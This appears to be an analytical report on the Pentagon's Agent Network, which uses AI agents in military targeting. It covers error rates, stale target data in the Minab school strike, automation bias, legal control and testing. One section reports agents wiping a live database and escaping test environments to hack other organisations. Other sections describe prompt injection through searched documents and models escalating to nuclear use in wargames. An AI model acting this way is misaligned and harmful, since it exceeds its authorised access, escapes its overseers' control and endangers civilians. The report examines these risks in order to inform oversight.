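| Only 5 of the vehicles are launchers | 4 or 5 | About 100 | 4% |
| The model detects every launcher | 50 | About 100 | 33% |
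| The false alarm rate falls to 0.1% | 45 | About 10 | 82% |
| A second sensor with the same error rates must agree | 40 or 41 | About 1 | 98% |

Requiring a second sensor to confirm each alert removes nearly all the false ones, but staff would then miss nine or ten launchers instead of five. The check works this well only if the two sensors' errors are unrelated. A timber lorry with the outline of a launcher could cause a false alert on both a radar and a camera.

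Agents could do some of this second checking by searching for radio reports or past movements that fit each alert. If they only rewrote the vision model's labels as fluent sentences, staff would still have about 100 false alerts, and these might look more convincing.

### Old and missing data

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a missile strike hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). CNN's sources said that within a week, an initial US assessment indicated the US was responsible. The strike came four months before the Pentagon launched Agent Network, and no public evidence connects the two.

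Satellite images from 2013 showed the school inside a Revolutionary Guard compound. Images from 2016 showed a fence between the two and a separate entrance for the school. The US target database still relied on the older information, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which drew on CNN's reporting. A surveillance tool had detected the change, but the finding never reached the database.

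Even a perfect model could not have corrected that database using only the data in it. If someone had asked the model for military sites in Minab, it would have listed the school and cited a real record. A test that scored the model against the database would have counted that answer as correct.

Agents with access to newer images might have helped by comparing the date of every target record with the latest picture and listing the sites that seemed to have changed. Analysts did not manage to update all the records before the war began, and software can do this sort of repetitive work quickly. But someone would still have had to act on the list. CNN's sources said the targeting platform already carried warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency".

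There are conflicting accounts of AI's role in the strike. In March, US officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the strike probably resulted from a common human error. In September, Bloomberg reported that an internal Pentagon investigation blamed outdated intelligence, late updates to satellite images and excessive trust in AI, according to a summary in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, *в США выявили цепочку ошибок, приведших к удару по школе в Иране* (2026). Neither account explains what any AI system contributed. The evidence for outdated intelligence is much stronger, because both CNN and Bloomberg reported it.

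A network of agents could also make old data harder to recognise. If an agent summarises a 2013 record today, the summary may carry today's date. A second agent could then treat a thirteen-year-old fact as new, and two summaries of the same record could look like two sources that agree. To avoid this, the software would have to keep the date of the original observation attached to every claim as agents pass it along.

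### Must language models fail at hard tasks?

Vishal Sikka argues that language models must fail at some tasks, even with better data, because they do too little computation. Defense One quoted this objection in its report on Agent Network's launch. The argument comes from *Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025), a short paper on language models in general that he wrote with Varin Sikka of Stanford University.

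They start by counting operations. If an input has *N* tokens and the model represents each one as a list of *d* numbers, the model performs roughly *N*² × *d* operations to process it. For a given model, that number depends only on the length of the input. On their computer, a small Llama model always performed 109,243,372,873 operations for a 17-token input, whether the input was a request to explain renewable energy or an algebra puzzle.

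Some tasks need more steps than a model can perform in 109 billion operations. If each of 12 aircraft could do ten different things, there would be a trillion combined plans, too many for the model to compare.

To generalize the argument, Sikka and Sikka use the time-hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. It shows that a computer with sufficiently more time can solve problems that it cannot solve with less. Some problems therefore take more than about *N*² × *d* steps, whatever procedure is used. Sikka and Sikka conclude that a model, or an agent built on one, "will unavoidably hallucinate" if its prompt contains a task that takes on the order of *n*³ steps or more, where *n* is the size of the task and *n* < *N*. They count a lucky guess as a hallucination too. They add that one agent cannot in general verify another's work on such a task, because checking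 the answer can take just as many steps.

The core of this argument is sound, since nothing can reliably complete a task in fewer steps than the task requires. But the conclusion about *n*³ is too strong. A task with 100 items would take about a million steps, far fewer than the small Llama model performed on a 17-token prompt. The theorem also proves only that some harder problems exist, not that any particular military task is one of them.

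Their example of verification has a similar weakness. They estimate that checking whether a route through 20 cities is the shortest means comparing about 10¹⁷ routes. That is true only if the checker tries every route, and they explicitly exclude shortcuts. Dynamic programming, a well-known method, finds the shortest route in roughly 400 million steps.

Agents can also spread the work on a hard problem over many tokens. Sikka and Sikka doubt that this is enough, because each token adds only the same limited amount of calculation and the number of reasoning tokens is too small for many complex tasks. The first argument is weak, since ordinary computers also solve hard problems by repeating simple operations. The second is better, but it applies mostly to tasks that would overwhelm an ordinary computer too.

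Agents can also hand calculations to other programs. Sikka and Sikka accept that researchers are using such combined systems to reduce the problem, and that several models can do more together than one. Their argument is a good reason to have ordinary programs do Agent Network's calculations, but it does not show that the whole network must fail.

The argument also does not explain the errors that matter most in targeting, such as mistaking a lorry for a launcher, because telling them apart is well within a model's computing power. The related proof in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) does not explain such errors either. Proving that errors must sometimes happen also does not establish how often they happen, a distinction that *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes in its title.

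Mathematics provides the clearest evidence that AI can get past the supposed limit. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of how fast the models have improved. One is AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, about fluid flow. The other is a reported formalisation of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, about prime numbers, in the language Lean. Lean checks every step of a proof, so an AI can try many arguments and keep one that passes.

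Nobody has a comparable checker for identifying targets. A program can confirm that an aircraft has enough fuel or that a building is not on the no-strike list, but it cannot confirm from a blurred image that a truck in a forest is a launcher, or that the list is complete. AI's success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that it will identify targets correctly.

### Consistency and visual perception

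Kelly and colleagues gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups of four, each with one original and three close variants (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants, they averaged 85.8 percent, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4 percent. Small, unrelated errors would produce roughly these results, because four answers that are each 97 percent likely to be right will all be right about 89 percent of the time.

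Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text, probably because reasoning cannot recover a detail that the model misread. *StateSight* (2026), a test of how well models work out spatial arrangements from pictures, also found that misreading the image was the most common error, ahead of faulty reasoning.

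The exam's failure rates are higher than a random set of easy questions would give, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. They preferred questions on which a failure would look absurd. Flawed questions may also cause some failures in tests like these. During early work on *HumanSightBench* (2026), another vision test, many apparent errors of perception turned out to come from unclear questions.

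The best models now do better than people on some visual tasks. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 94.2 percent of questions about the relative positions of objects, compared with 87.2 percent for people. On questions about whether objects were within a certain distance, the model scored 85.6 percent and people scored 71.3 percent. These gaps are approximate because the people and the models answered different sets of questions.

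A model could therefore judge the distance between two trucks better than an analyst and still miscount the trucks. How much this matters for Agent Network depends on whether its language models examine images or receive labels from Maven's specialised vision models. None of these tests covers Maven's models or military imagery. A command would need to run its own tests on images with the camouflage, smoke and bad weather that its sensors encounter, and repeat them on near-identical images.

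### Agents that exceed their instructions

An agent can also do something nobody asked for. Illia Pashkov, the founder of SINT Labs and editor of The Agent Times, told Defense One that agents had done weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon, but he pointed to a company whose agent wiped a live database. He said the danger was a "confident" agent working without a log or a person responsible for its decisions.

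In 2026, several AI companies disclosed more serious cases, in which their agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations, according to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026). In one case, an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a machine-learning company. Wayne Sok, who manages products for the Army's cyber defence, called it a "reality check" and noted that nobody had intended the attack.

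An agent that can only search intelligence records could not do the same damage, if its limits hold. The companies' test environments were also supposed to limit what the agents could reach. Letting an agent run code is especially risky because the code can do things that the person who allowed it never considered. The Pentagon has not disclosed what tools Agent Network's agents have.

The most likely failures in a system that only gives advice would be less dramatic. For example, an agent might ask a unit to move a sensor when its task was only to suggest the move. The request might improve the agent's answer, so a test that checked only the answer could miss the problem.

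The Army wants a complete log of actions taken by agents that defend its own computer networks, a "master kill switch" that stops pending actions within seconds, and an "undo" function. These safeguards are sensible for software that changes network settings, but they would be less useful once a commander had acted on a bad option, because nobody can undo a strike.

### Escalation in simulated crises

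Agents that draft courses of action might also favour force too readily. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) describes early simulations in which language models ran invented countries. Most of the models escalated, and in rare cases one launched a nuclear attack. GPT-4-Base explained one attack by writing, "I just want to have peace in the world." Developers have replaced those models several times since, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

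Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer models in longer crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose an action from a list ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. The list included eight kinds of concession, from a minimal one to complete surrender, but no model ever chose one.

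Time pressure seemed to make GPT-5.2 more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons. It used them in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This could be relevant to a system built for urgent decisions, but Payne set deadlines only in certain scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

The study has other limits. It covered only 21 games, and no people played the same games for comparison. Payne programmed random accidents that sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one, and these accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. The models were playing leaders in a contest that one side would win, which is a different job from advising a commander.

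*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models in a role closer to an adviser's. The team, from CSIS and Scale AI, gave eight models 151 scenarios and asked which course of action a state should choose. They varied the state and added sentences that raised the stakes, producing 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options shuffled, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

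In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model. Each model recommended actual use in less than 2 percent of its answers. The models chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States, which may partly reflect real differences in nuclear policy.

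The length of Payne's games explains only part of the gap between the two studies. His games averaged roughly 16 turns, and a model with a 2 percent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would use one in about 28 percent of games that long. Payne's much higher rates probably also reflect the opponent, the pressure to win and the different choices available.

For a staff using agents, the inconsistency that Jensen and colleagues found may matter more than the averages. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43 percent of the crisis prompts. On 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once would see a single confident recommendation and not know that another run might have produced a different one. Asking the question several times and showing the range of answers would help, although a model can also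 be consistently wrong.

Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' and no correct answers to score them against. The models had to pick from a fixed list that did not include requesting more information or proposing talks with conditions. When the team added "none of the above" to a small sample of the crisis prompts, models chose it 19 percent of the time. Jensen and colleagues also cite an earlier US–China wargame in which models' responses could be more aggressive than those of national security experts.

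Agent Network's agents are more likely to propose moving a ship than firing a nuclear missile, and nobody has published a test like Payne's games for everyday military options. The most relevant warning may be that no model in those games made a concession. If agents rarely propose withdrawing or waiting, a commander may not consider either. A command could reduce that risk by requiring every set of options to include at least one without force, then checking that the agents described it as fairly as the others.

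### Hostile manipulation

Enemies will also try to cause mistakes. Armies have long used decoys, false radio messages and planted documents to mislead intelligence staff. Agents that search the same sources could pass on the same false information much faster than people do.

Language models receive both their instructions and the documents they search as text, so hostile text in a document could change how an agent behaves as well as what information it has. The agent might leave out an important record, rank a threat wrongly or reveal restricted information. An agent that reads public social media is more exposed to this than one that reads only US radar reports.

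If several commands used the same agents, an attack that worked against one command might work against all of them, although a repair could also reach them all quickly. Sok raised a similar concern about the Army's cyber agents, warning that "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed".

Developers can limit the harm by giving each agent access only to what it needs and by keeping outside text away from agents that can take important actions. Staff can also require confirmation from a source that the enemy is unlikely to control. Checking takes time, so an enemy could create so many false alerts that staff could not examine the real ones.

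## Does a commander who approves each strike stay in control?

The Pentagon's main safeguard against an agent's mistake is the person who reads its output. In the launch release, the Department of War promises that commanders will "remain in charge of every decision", so the authority to order a strike stays with them. But a commander who can refuse any strike still has very little control without enough information to tell a good option from a bad one and enough time to review it.

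### Does Directive 3000.09 cover Agent Network?

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapon systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary does not define "appropriate", so officials can accept less human judgment for shooting down an incoming missile than for bombing a building.

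The directive does not require a person to approve every strike. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Most such weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. The Pentagon was therefore wrong to tell NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

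The directive excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", so it probably does not cover agents that only search databases and recommend options. The Pentagon could instead treat the agents, Maven and the missile as one weapon system. That system would probably still be semi-autonomous under the directive, because the category includes systems that point out possible targets to an operator and rank the ones the operator selects. Semi-autonomous weapons must meet the Department of Defense's rules on testing and human judgment but do not need the three officials' approval.

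The Pentagon said Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". Under the same definitions in the directive, an agent that points out a possible target has not selected it, as long as an operator makes the final choice. Agents could therefore find and propose every target in a campaign without contradicting the Pentagon's statement.

*AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, argues that the Pentagon left such software out of the directive because it wrongly assumed that software preserves human judgment if it doesn't fire anything. They want the directive to cover it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and proposes treating the kill chain's software as a weapon system in its own right.

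The Pentagon had a chance to make that change in 2026. On 5 June, less than three weeks before the Agent Network launch, Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. According to Senator Ruben Gallego's office, the update was supposed to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which suggests it would loosen the rules rather than widen them. Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how he would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or restricted commanders' judgment. The deadline fell in early September, but no new version appears to be public.

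In April 2026, the Pentagon also approved a revised targeting doctrine that allows AI a larger role in designating targets, according to a Bloomberg report based on internal documents and relayed by Amoussou (2026) in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*. Some of the human checks in the 2018 manual may therefore have changed.

### What the law of war requires a commander to know

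The law of war applies to an attack no matter what software helped plan it. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) explains two of its main principles. Under distinction, soldiers may attack enemy forces but may not deliberately attack civilians. Under proportionality, they must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military value of the attack, and hold back if the harm would be excessive.

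Precaution is the duty to do what is feasible to check the target and reduce civilian harm, and to call off the attack if the facts change. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) examines how recommendation software affects this duty.

For a suspected missile launcher on a road, the three duties lead to different questions.

| Duty | What the commander needs to know | How agents could help |
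|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Is it a launcher, and how recent is the evidence? | Compare the image with other reports and flag old data |
| Proportionality | Who is nearby, and what would destroying it achieve? | Estimate the harm, though weighing it against the gain is a human judgment |
| Precaution | Is there time for another look, or a smaller weapon that would do? | List the sensors and weapons within reach |

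The law judges commanders on the information reasonably available at the time, so they do not have to be certain, and an honest mistake can be lawful. Fast software could make this standard more demanding. If an agent can compare a target record with last week's satellite image in ten seconds, a commander will find it hard to argue that the check was not feasible.

The law also permits attacks on military targets but doesn't require them. Armed forces leave many lawful targets alone, sometimes only because they lack the staff to find them all. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) argues that AI weakens this practical limit. In his illustration, people might identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could identify 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. A commander could properly approve each strike and still wage a far more destructive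 campaign than anyone intended.

Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, presents this as theory. He says it is an open question whether armies without such software would destroy much less in a bitter urban war. One remedy he discusses is to presume that an AI-assisted strike is illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. He accepts that an enemy might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians.

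### How approval can become a formality

Suppose an officer receives 30 strike proposals in an hour, each with a confidence score, and the first 29 are sound. Approving the last one takes a click. Rejecting it means finding a reason, perhaps by phoning an analyst who is busy with other cases. If the officer rejects a strike on a launcher and it then fires on a ship, someone will ask why the officer rejected the strike, but nobody is likely to ask about an approval unless it goes badly wrong.

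A shortlist that leaves out options adds to this pressure. If it offers an officer only three kinds of strike, nothing on it suggests identifying the vehicle first. According to War on the Rocks (2026), alternatives may never reach the reviewer, or may appear only nominally, when time is so short that approval becomes "a procedural act". Rosen and Anderson-Samways similarly write that the software structures the decision "before the human enters it".

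These are reasons to expect poor checking, but whether officers really behave this way is a question for experiments.

### Do soldiers trust AI too much?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The paper compared the cadets with 702 young people with some university education from an earlier survey, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023),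 which had given the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and the public 9.0 percent. About half of those rounds contained good advice. In rounds where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public, after adjusting for age, skill and other differences. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested, so what the Pentagon tells staff about an agent's testing could affect how much they trust it.

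Both groups seemed to reject good advice far more often, at about 45 percent. That figure probably overstates their distrust, because Kahn and colleagues counted everyone who kept their first answer as rejecting the advice. This may have included cadets who already agreed with the AI, since the study analysed 516 of the cadets' rounds, about as many as one would expect if it had included rounds where they agreed.

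The cadets in the experiment had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. A commander using Agent Network would instead see the agents' options first and might never form an independent view. The experiment also could not measure how often people overlook something because the software gives no alert, which is a particular risk when agents scan on a staff's behalf.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, comes closer to real targeting. They rebuilt the interface of an AI targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if many civilians might be harmed. The difference disappeared when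 the information was more detailed.

The three researchers found no automation bias. But willingness to approve does not measure how many mistakes people catch, since someone can be warier of software than of a colleague and still miss the software's mistakes. The participants also faced no real enemy and probably knew that researchers would examine their choices.

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 Australian officer cadets watch video clips of a stranger approaching and decide whether to shoot. Some clips had labels like those a vision AI would add, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect, even for the 27 cadets who saw blurred footage. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

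Other research found that people trusted machines more. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports that random advice from an AI cut people's accuracy by about 20 percent in two simulations of decisions to kill. Participants were less willing to change their minds after identifying someone as a civilian than after identifying someone as an enemy, so bad advice was more likely to persuade them to hold back than to kill.

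The type of participant may explain some of the disagreement. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers paid to finish quickly, while experts doing realistic tasks showed little or no bias. This is encouraging for the Pentagon, whose officers are trained and have a strong reason to care whether the answer is right.

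None of these military experiments tested experienced staff who had worked for months with software that was nearly always right. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people missed more errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If 97 percent of an agent's options were sound, an officer would see a bad one about once in every 33 options. Officers might catch a smaller share of an agent's mistakes as those mistakes became rarer.

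### AI target lists in Gaza

Israel's use of AI in Gaza is the best-known example of human approval that may have been a formality, though the facts are disputed. Press reports in 2024 described software called Lavender that listed people suspected of belonging to armed groups. *Black Box Warfare*, in a passage a reader quoted under Schneier's post, counts more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the war. It also mentions reports that officers approved some of them in as little as 20 seconds. At 20 seconds each, one person could approve 37,000 targets in about 206 hours, or about five working weeks.

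The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. According to *JUSTICE*, a legal journal, under the army's principles only a military commander can make the final decision to use force. The journal also lists automation bias among the challenges of using AI.

Kahn and colleagues think the reports of decisions made in seconds were probably incorrect. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the important human decision came earlier, when commanders chose that level. A commander who lowers the score needed to put someone on a list from 0.9 to 0.7 may add thousands of names, many of them wrong, before any officer reviews one.

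The army's principle does not settle the dispute either, since a commander can make the final decision in 20 seconds. Outsiders could judge how good the checks were only if they had the review times, the share of targets that officers rejected and the number that later proved wrong.

### The strike on a school in Minab

The US strike on the school in Minab shows that human checks can fail even if AI plays no part. Central Command was attacking the Iranian base next door. According to The New York Times, a preliminary military inquiry found that its officers created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data.

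The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* notes that recent satellite images clearly showed a school, with painted walls, play areas and sports fields, and no sign of military use. But Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that reviewers who had only the old information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new photos with old ones. A commander could have read the whole target record carefully and still approved the strike.

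The warnings about old intelligence that The New Arab reported did not prevent this, because officials ignored them. A stronger safeguard would block an old target until someone opened a recent image and recorded what it showed.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) calls the use of outdated intelligence a failure to take all feasible precautions. The circumstances support that view, because staff probably had more time to check this target than they would have had for a mobile launcher. A school is a fixed site, and the strike came on the first day of a campaign that the US began.

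Nobody has established what part AI played in the Minab strike. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify priority targets and help choose weapons, but they were describing the whole campaign. Semafor's sources blamed people for the strike, and heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* found that a chatbot such as Claude had apparently not played a decisive role. But Bloomberg reported in September that an internal inquiry listed excessive trust in AI among the causes.

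The inquiry could settle the question if it showed who or what put the school on the list and what the approving officer saw. Five months after the strike, the Pentagon had neither accepted responsibility nor released its findings, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*.

### Could agents make strikes more careful?

Commanders have never checked every report or considered every option themselves. Their staff decide what to bring them, and staff officers get tired, forget things and favour their own plans. By this argument, a shortlist from an agent threatens a commander's control no more than one from staff does. The agent's searches can also be logged in full, which gives a more complete record than a staff officer's memory.

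People also make deadly mistakes when they overrule machines. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

In the Australian experiment, the researchers used a model to estimate that 94 percent of decisions were correct when the stranger wore military clothing and carried a rifle. When the same stranger held an oddly shaped camera instead, the estimate fell to 32 percent, so about two-thirds of the cadets would have shot someone holding a camera. A correct AI label made no measurable difference, so accurate software can't prevent such mistakes if people ignore it.

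Agents could help most with checks that staff now skip for lack of time, such as comparing every old target record with a recent image. Even Rosen and Anderson-Samways, who want tighter rules, describe a case where the software would help. A target is about to move, and the only weapon in range has a larger blast than the one in the original plan. The software updates the estimate of civilian harm, and the commander and a military lawyer weigh that harm against the risk of letting the target escape.

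Faster preparation can also free people for harder decisions. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* suggests that, ideally, people would hand technical details to the software and spend more time on questions such as whether a strike is lawful.

This is a good argument for using agents to check targets, but a weaker one for using them to speed up approvals. Faster approvals help civilians only if commanders spend the time they save on checking. If they spend it on more strikes, as Shereshevsky fears, total harm to civilians might rise even if each strike were more accurate.

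### Who is responsible for a wrongful strike?

The Pentagon told NOTUS that "the human operator and the chain of command," not the software, are responsible for whether staff use AI lawfully. The Pentagon's answer leaves open which person should answer for a mistake, since the chain of command runs from a junior officer to the President.

Several people contributed to the Minab strike. Someone left an old record in the database, officers turned it into coordinates, officials did not act on the warnings and a commander approved the attack. Each of them relied on someone else's work. Agent Network would also involve the people who set the agents' rules, the team that chose the model and the companies that supplied the software.

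Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose naming one accountable person in the chain of command for each attack in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. That person would have a strong reason to check the AI's output, but could also become the scapegoat for an error hidden several steps earlier. Kahn and colleagues point out that if staff follow official procedures and so trust an AI more than its accuracy justifies, the fault lies with the senior leaders responsible for those procedures. A fairer rule would hold the approving officer responsible for the judgment and a second named official responsible for whether the software was fit for that use.

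The Australian Army Research Centre describes a concern that soldiers will take less care if they can blame their technology. Criminal law may do little to prevent this, since prosecutors usually have to prove more than an honest mistake. The state is still responsible for what its armed forces do, but that gives an individual officer little reason to check the evidence more carefully before approving a strike.

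### What would make approval meaningful?

The Pentagon has published little about what a commander using Agent Network will see. The table compares what the Pentagon has disclosed with the conditions that would make a commander's approval a real check.

| Condition | Purpose | What the Pentagon has said about Agent Network |
|---|---|---|
| Visible sources, with dates | An officer can open the original report and see how old it is | Nothing, though Lumbra advertises source tracing in its own product |
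| Stated uncertainty | "Possible launcher" does not turn into "launcher" | Only that options will be "clearly presented" |
| Time to review | An officer can question the evidence and consult a lawyer | Options arrive "within seconds", with no minimum time for review |
| A record of rejected options | Commanders and investigators can see what the agents left out | Nothing |
| A named person responsible | Someone has a reason to check | A general promise of "accountability", with no post named |

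The system may already have some of these features. A Department of Defense directive requires weapon systems to use technology and data sources that the relevant staff can understand, explain and audit. If the department extended the directive to recommendation software, that rule would cover much of what the table lists.

Showing sources is useful only if officers open them. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, and that designs that make people verify the answer work best. For a planned strike, an officer could look at the latest image and record a judgment before seeing the agents' recommendation, as the West Point cadets did. This would take a few minutes, which staff can usually spare when the target is a bridge but perhaps not when it is a launcher about to fire.

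Review times could therefore depend on the target. A command might allow quick approval for a warship far out at sea and require a longer review wherever civilians might be present. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want an operator to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage. That would be safer but would give up much of the speed the Pentagon wants from the agents.

The record of rejected options should include the reason for each rejection. If the agents rejected sending a drone to identify a vehicle because it would take 25 minutes, the commander might decide that the wait was acceptable. Agents can't record an option they never considered, so staff would still need to ask what was missing. CSET recommends that units appoint an officer to document AI flaws and users' mistakes, as the armed forces already do for accidents.

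A command could test how well its officers check options by adding some with known flaws during exercises and counting how many the officers reject. If officers approve the flawed options as readily as the sound ones, their approval isn't working as a check. The approval rate in real operations would be a poor measure of how well they check, because if 95 percent of the options are sound, a careful officer should approve about 95 percent of all options.

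## Who tests and oversees Agent Network?

The Pentagon has not said who will carry out the "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" it promised for Agent Network. The Pentagon AI office's own test team, the armed services' test organisations or the department's independent operational test office could do the work, overseen by congressional committees. In 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth was pressing the AI office to deliver software faster, and the Pentagon was asking Congress to cut the independent office's budget by two-thirds.

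### What the January memo changed

In his January strategy memo for the Department of War, Hegseth ordered officials to eliminate "blockers" in areas including contracting, hiring, and test and evaluation. He may have meant obstacles to testing, such as a shortage of test data, or testing itself. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which makes the second reading more likely. In a speech reported by Air University, an Air Force education centre, he said the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

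Either reading puts pressure on testers. Under the memo, they will probably have to justify taking more time for a test, whereas normally a programme manager would have to justify skipping one.

Hegseth also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with power to waive any requirement not set by statute. Several of the Pentagon's main rules on AI are department policy, not law, including Directive 3000.09 and a 2024 manual on testing AI. Courtney (2026) explains in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that the manual requires government testers to use data that the contractor did not use to train the model. Without that rule, a vision model could score well by recognising images from its training data. The board could presumably waive the rule for an urgent project.

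The under secretary for research and engineering was assigned to set up this board and also reviews the monthly progress of the Pace-Setting Projects. The same official is therefore responsible for the projects' speed and for the board that can remove rules slowing them down. The Pentagon does not appear to have published any of the board's decisions.

The 30-day rule for new AI models may be the hardest to reconcile with full testing. Courtney, a US Navy lieutenant who studies how the military buys AI, found that the Army, Navy and Air Force routinely take three to six months, or longer, to authorise software for their networks. The Army may need one authorisation for a headquarters network and another for equipment in the field. To meet Hegseth's deadline, staff could shorten the review, accept another organisation's approval, or approve a platform once and then replace the models inside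 it.

Approving the platform makes sense for security, because the surrounding software still controls what a new model can reach. But the approval doesn't show whether the new model reads intelligence reports as well as the old one did. Suppose a supplier releases a model every 90 days and a command needs 90 days to test its agents with each one. If the command installs each model 30 days after its release, its agents will spend 60 of every 90 days running on a model whose tests are unfinished. Testing the riskiest tasks first would reduce the danger.

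The AI office must also report monthly on how quickly each project deploys its software. Hegseth asked for measures of "mission impact" too, which could include accuracy, but he did not mention error rates. He considers slowness a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". That view matters most when test results are mixed, because officials who share it will tend to field the software and fix it later.

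### The Pentagon's case for speed

Hegseth's main reason is that the US is in a race and its commercial models are becoming "smarter and more robust every day". He wrote that troops should not have to use versions that are months or years old. He also wants developers to learn by putting software in operators' hands and "gathering feedback within days not years".

There is a good argument for fielding new models quickly, because familiarity doesn't make an old model safe. If a new model misreads half as many reports, a six-month review delays that improvement by six months. Operators can also spot problems and help developers fix them, as soldiers did in the Army's Scarlet Dragon exercises.

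But those were exercises, and Hegseth's argument is much stronger for office software than for targeting, because learning from use depends on finding out quickly that something went wrong. Someone who asks an agent to draft a report can spot a bad paragraph the same afternoon, while a strike on the wrong building may look like a success until somebody investigates. Five months after the strike on the school in Minab, the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

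Courtney accepts the need for speed and proposes matching the length of review to the risk. Chatbots and other office tools would go through 72 hours of automated checks. Tools for intelligence analysis would get a 15-day review if another service had already certified the model. Targeting software would need the full process, and one joint body would make the decision.

Agent Network would be hard to classify under this scheme. An agent that summarises radio intercepts could be classed as an aid for intelligence analysis, even though its summary may become the main reason for proposing a target. If officials classified each agent separately, most of the network could pass through the 15-day review. It would be safer to classify an agent by the most serious decision its output can affect.

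### What a full test would involve

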